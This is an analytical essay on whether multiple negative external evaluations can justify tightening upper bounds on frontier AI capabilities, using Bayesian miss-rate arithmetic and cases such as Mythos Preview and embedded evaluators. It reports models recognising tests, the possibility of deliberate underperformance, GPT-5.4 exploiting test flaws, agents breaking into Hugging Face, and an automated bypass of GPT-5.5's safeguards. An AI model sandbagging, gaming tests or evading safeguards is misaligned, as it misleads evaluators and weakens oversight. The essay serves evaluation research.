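A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may treat the model as having it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Suppose several outside teams then look for the capability and none of them finds it. The developer could argue that the precaution is no longer necessary, much as an operator with a second gauge could argue for running a vessel at a higher pressure. The argument has four premises:

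1. The evaluations all bear on the same capability.
2. The chance that each one would miss the capability, if it were there, is roughly known.
3. The evaluations would not miss it for the same reason.
4. What holds in the tests will also hold in use, even after people find better ways of eliciting the model's abilities.

If all four are true and several tests fail to bring out the capability, the model is unlikely to have it. The developer can then justify a tighter upper limit on what the model can do.

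### Three negative results

Suppose the capability is as likely to be present as absent, and three teams test for it. Each test misses a real capability 30% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. Let M be the chance that every test misses a capability the model has. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

probability that the capability is present after all the tests fail to find it = M/(1 + M)

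If the misses are independent, M is 0.3³, or 0.027, and the probability falls from 50% to 2.6%.

Now suppose that, when the capability is present, there is a 10% chance that a common cause makes every test miss it. Each test still misses 30% of the time overall, so it must miss 22.2% of the time in the other 90% of cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. M is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³, or 0.110, and three negative results leave a 9.9% probability that the capability is present.

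| Number of negative results | Probability the capability is present, independent misses | Probability with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 9.1% |

The common cause alone leaves 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, so further tests of the same sort add almost nothing after the third. Halving the common cause from 10% to 5% would help more, because three tests would then leave 6.3%, which is below the 9.1% that would remain at 10% even with unlimited tests.

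Even if the tests miss independently, three negative results leave the probability above 1%. In the earlier example, where the harm was 100 times as costly as the safeguards, the safeguards stopped being worthwhile below that level. A fourth independent negative result would lower the probability to 0.8%. If the misses share the common cause, no number of negative results would lower it below 1%, even from a starting probability of 10%.

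### Three measurements of Claude Mythos Preview

A test unrelated to the capability gives the same result whether or not the model has it, so its negative result should not count. If one of the three tests above is irrelevant, the probability that the model has the capability, assuming independent misses, goes back up from 2.6% to 8.3%.

Outside groups measured Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in several ways. METR used its time-horizon measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and made a separate index for cybersecurity.

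| Group | What it measured | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of software task that the model completes half the time | At least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours |
| UK AISI | Completing a 32-step attack on a simulated network | The first model to finish, in at least one of ten attempts |
| Epoch AI | Combined score on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks | A major advance in writing exploits |

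The METR result comes from The Decoder, the AISI result from *How good is Mythos?* and the cybersecurity index from Epoch AI.

All three results show a very capable model, but they measure different things. METR measures what the model can do half the time, while finishing one of AISI's ranges once in ten attempts requires much less reliability. A model that succeeds on only 6.7% of attempts has an even chance of finishing at least once in ten. AISI built its ranges because shorter hacking exercises test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps together. Epoch AI's cybersecurity benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a weakness, but an attacker also has to find one.

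Some evidence points to a common underlying ability. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared combined benchmark scores with METR's time horizons for 14 reasoning models and found that the two fitted a line closely (R² = 0.977). He used the line to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview before METR had published a result. This is less impressive than it sounds, because newer models tend to do better on everything, so almost any two measures of ability will rise together. METR's later figure of 16 hours was also a minimum rather than a central estimate.

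A single scale also hides differences between skills that matter for a threshold. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models do better at software engineering and worse at math than their general scores suggest. An upper limit on the general score would therefore be too low for software engineering. The same could be true of a dangerous skill that few of the benchmarks test.

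If METR's errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a second estimate with the same centre, equal precision and independent errors would lower the upper end of METR's interval from 55 hours to about 42. Donahue's prediction from benchmark scores is not independent, because he fitted his line to METR's earlier horizons. If METR's tasks make every model look less capable than it is, his prediction will also be too low.

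METR's tests were also running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that most reasonable changes to METR's calculations would lower its recent 50% horizons. That is reassuring for an upper bound, but it concerns only METR's analysis of the results, not whether METR brought out everything the models could do.

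None of these outside results lowered a limit that Anthropic had set. According to *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model. Progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analyst places the bend in the trend. Anthropic attributed the speedup to advances by human researchers.

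### Trials closer to the real task

Laboratory trials with people come closer to measuring what a biological threshold is about. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

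Of the novices with AI models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial found no significant benefit, but with about 76 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would almost double the success rate. For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

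Someone setting a pessimistic bound should use the 2.62 figure, not "no significant difference". That figure applies only to novices using models from the summer of 2025. A trial that measured the difference in completion rates for the whole sequence to within 2 percentage points would need about 1,100 people in each group, and newer models would probably replace the tested ones before it finished.

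Before the trial, models had beaten the average expert on questions about virology experiments, which suggested that they might help novices a great deal. The trial provides evidence, which question sets could not, that those scores overstated the help a novice could get at the time.

Evaluators could check a model's ability to do AI research in a similar way. Suppose they give an AI agent the research questions from two unpublished papers and ask the researchers who wrote the papers to judge its work. The agent does all the engineering, but the researchers reject both results.

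This test would be demanding because the judges know the research question well and the model cannot have read the answer. But it would cover only two papers. Even if those papers were typical of AI research, two rejections would show only that the agent's success rate is below 78%, with 95% confidence.

### How well anyone knows the miss rate

The worked example used a miss rate of 30%. Suppose instead that evaluators do not know how good their elicitation is, and think it equally likely that all three tests have a miss rate of 10% or that all three have a miss rate of 50%. The average is still 30%, so one negative result still leaves a probability of 23.1%. But the chance that all three miss is now (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2, or 0.063, so three negative results leave 5.9% instead of 2.6%. Not knowing the miss rate has the same effect as a common cause, because if the rate is high for one test, it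 is high for all of them.

One way to estimate miss rates is to compare what different teams find. Suppose two teams test a model for many abilities. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, so it misses about 20%. The second found 8 of the first team's 12, so it misses about 33%. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. If the teams tend to miss the same abilities, the estimated miss rates will be too low, because abilities that both miss appear on neither list.

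### Why separate teams might miss the same thing

Outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for access. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. Each of these improves the test, but if a developer gives several teams the same misconfigured model or mistaken guide, their tests may all go wrong for the same reason.

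Time is another shared limit. METR tested Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. A year earlier, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said it had little time with OpenAI's o3 and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. If every team has only a few weeks before release, they may all miss an ability that takes months to bring out.

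Short deadlines can also lead different teams to use the same tools. Three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the reports from these agents often missed key details or were overconfident. If several teams use similar models to read their results, they may all overlook the same evidence.

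Elicitation methods are also becoming more alike, partly on purpose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says the company now gives evaluators specific advice on drawing out a model's full ability and asks those who test capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex.

Good advice lowers each test's miss rate but may make the remaining misses more correlated. Suppose it reduces the miss rate from 30% to 20%, but half of that 20% comes from a weakness in the advice that affects every team. One negative result then leaves a probability of 16.7% instead of 23.1%. Three negative results, however, leave 9.2%, compared with 2.6% for three independent tests with the original 30% miss rate. OpenAI describes Codex as a floor, so evaluators can run that baseline first and then try their own methods, which would avoid much of this problem.

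Independent teams can also miss the same capabilities because they use similar computing budgets. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the budget in one of its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving when the budget ran out. Ten teams that all stopped at 10 million tokens would miss anything the model can do only with more.

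If a model has seen a test's answers in training, its score will usually be too high, which is the safe direction of error for an upper limit. Failure on leaked questions is slightly stronger evidence of inability, because the model failed despite the help. Leaks can still indirectly cause evaluators to miss an ability. Evaluators may dismiss a real success as memorised, and a model that has seen a public test may recognise it when it comes up again.

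A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”* reported that in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, later put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The two percentages come from different tests, so they do not show a trend.

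GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway, scoring between 99.6% and 100%, so a model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose. But if a model did hide an ability whenever it recognised a test, separate teams using different methods would all see the same false failure, making this a nearly perfect common cause. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning so that they can look for signs of this, which helps as long as the reasoning reveals the intention.

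### What changes after the tests

People keep finding better ways to use a model during the months or years it is deployed. Suppose three independent negative results leave a 2.6% chance that today's methods could bring out the capability, and there is a further 5% chance that somebody finds a new method that works while the model is deployed. The total chance is then about 7.5%. Repeating today's tests cannot reduce the 5%, though a strong team with a generous budget might anticipate some of the later methods.

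Attackers can build new tools quickly. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a way around them that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The experts then used Codex to build software that applied the method automatically across long tasks. A team that only typed requests into a chat window would have underestimated what an attacker could do.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the budget and software they used, and that they describe the result as a lower-bound estimate if performance is still rising when testing stops. A developer could also set an upper limit to expire when someone publishes a much better elicitation method or when computing becomes cheap enough for ordinary users to exceed the tested budget. The developer would then need some way to add safeguards to a model already in use, which is impossible once it has published the weights.

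Some dangers arise before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development, so these tests could not have caught them. An upper limit based on the final version comes too late for risks inside the company.

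### Repeating a method or using another

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. In confirmation, outsiders repeat the developer's tests, or review its methods or its reasoning from results to safety claims without rerunning the tests. In robustness assessments, they choose their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they contribute expertise the developer lacks.

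A different test can lower the probability that a capability is present much more than a repeat of the same test. Suppose the developer's test misses the capability 30% of the time, and 25 of those 30 percentage points come from causes that would also make an exact repeat miss it. A negative repeat lowers the probability only from 23.1%, after the first negative result, to 20.2%. A negative result from a different test with the same miss rate but no shared causes of error would lower it to 8.3%.

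Repeats are still useful for finding mistakes in how the developer ran its test. The Forum mentions prompts that matter more than expected, biased scoring and the wrong settings. It recommends focusing repeats on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. A technical fault like the one that made ChatGPT agent give up after 15 seconds would probably disappear in a repeat, but a badly chosen set of questions would not.

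Reviewing a method can be better than repeating it when the test is expensive. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see what attackers could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to do this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outsiders instead reviewed the experiments over several weeks, and that OpenAI changed its training process in response. The review probably made this test less likely to miss something, but it did not add a second test.

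METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in a similar way. For one review of the company's claims about automated AI research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this access can find a hidden assumption that no test would reveal. But if METR's view of the model's ability is based on Anthropic's results, METR's agreement should not count as another negative result.

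The Forum says that confidence in a model's safety grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. It also warns reviewers not to accept absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The two statements are compatible if the reviewer asks how likely each method was to find the capability if the model had it. Three searches that would probably have missed the capability provide very little evidence that it is absent, even if their methods differ.

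### Embedded evaluators

Several of these weaknesses arise because outsiders know too little about the model. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments but does accept access to models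 and free use of them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

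Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. It has the most limited of Anthropic's three levels of access, even though its work bears more directly on a capability threshold than most embedded evaluation does.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims about whether its models could secretly work against their developers, including whether training rewarded this and whether monitors would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of this type and can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's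 researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

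Restrictions like these matter for a bound because OpenAI's choices could hide the same evidence from several groups. Apollo can at least say when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something weakens its conclusions, so readers would know to trust a negative result less.

With better access, evaluators could make a stronger argument from several negative results. They could check training data for leaked questions and test earlier versions of a model for an ability that later seems to vanish. They could also run longer tests and measure miss rates. But OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. They may show that a model is unlikely to misbehave or that monitors would catch it, which is a different safety argument from showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. If these assessments find no problems, that would be little reason to think the model could not help someone make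 a weapon.

### Tightening the upper limit or raising the lower one

Independent evaluations have so far mostly shown what models can do. The July 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is usually only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It adds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

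Outside evaluators sometimes lower an estimate. METR first calculated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then cut it to about 6 hours after its staff read through the model's successes and found that some came from exploiting flaws in the tests. But this corrected METR's own measurement. A clearer case of tightening would be a developer dropping a precautionary rating because outsiders had failed to find a capability. None of the outside assessments of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos Preview is reported to have had that effect, although a company might make such a decision without publishing the reason.

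Independent evaluations can raise the lower bound on a model's ability before deployment. Suppose a model's true ability on some scale is 100, and each team elicits between 60% and 100% of it, with every value equally likely. One team's result averages 80, while the best result from three independent teams averages 90. The best result is a valid lower bound regardless of assumptions about elicitation, as long as the successes are genuine.

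If evaluators know that every team brings out at least 60% of the true ability, the best result also gives an upper bound. With one team, they can be 95% confident that the true ability is no more than 1.61 times its result, which gives an average bound of 129. With three independent teams, they can multiply the best result by only 1.34, and the average bound falls to 120. Evaluators should use the best of the three results instead of averaging them like pressure readings, because poor elicitation makes every result too low.

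Using three teams therefore moves both bounds closer to the true value, but the upper bound needs much more support. If a team can fall below 60%, the multiplier is too small. If all three teams use the same methods and fall short by the same amount, their best result is no better than one team's, and a bound calculated with the smaller multiplier will be too low 37% of the time instead of 5%.

Independent evaluations best support a tighter bound when the claim is narrow and concerns ordinary misuse, such as whether novices with a given budget can complete a given task using a model whose weights remain private. This is because evaluators can spend more than those users, measure how often their tests miss abilities on similar harmless tasks, and run trials with people. The support is weakest for well-funded states and for models that might conceal their abilities, because nobody has a good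 estimate of how often the tests would miss what such users or models could do.
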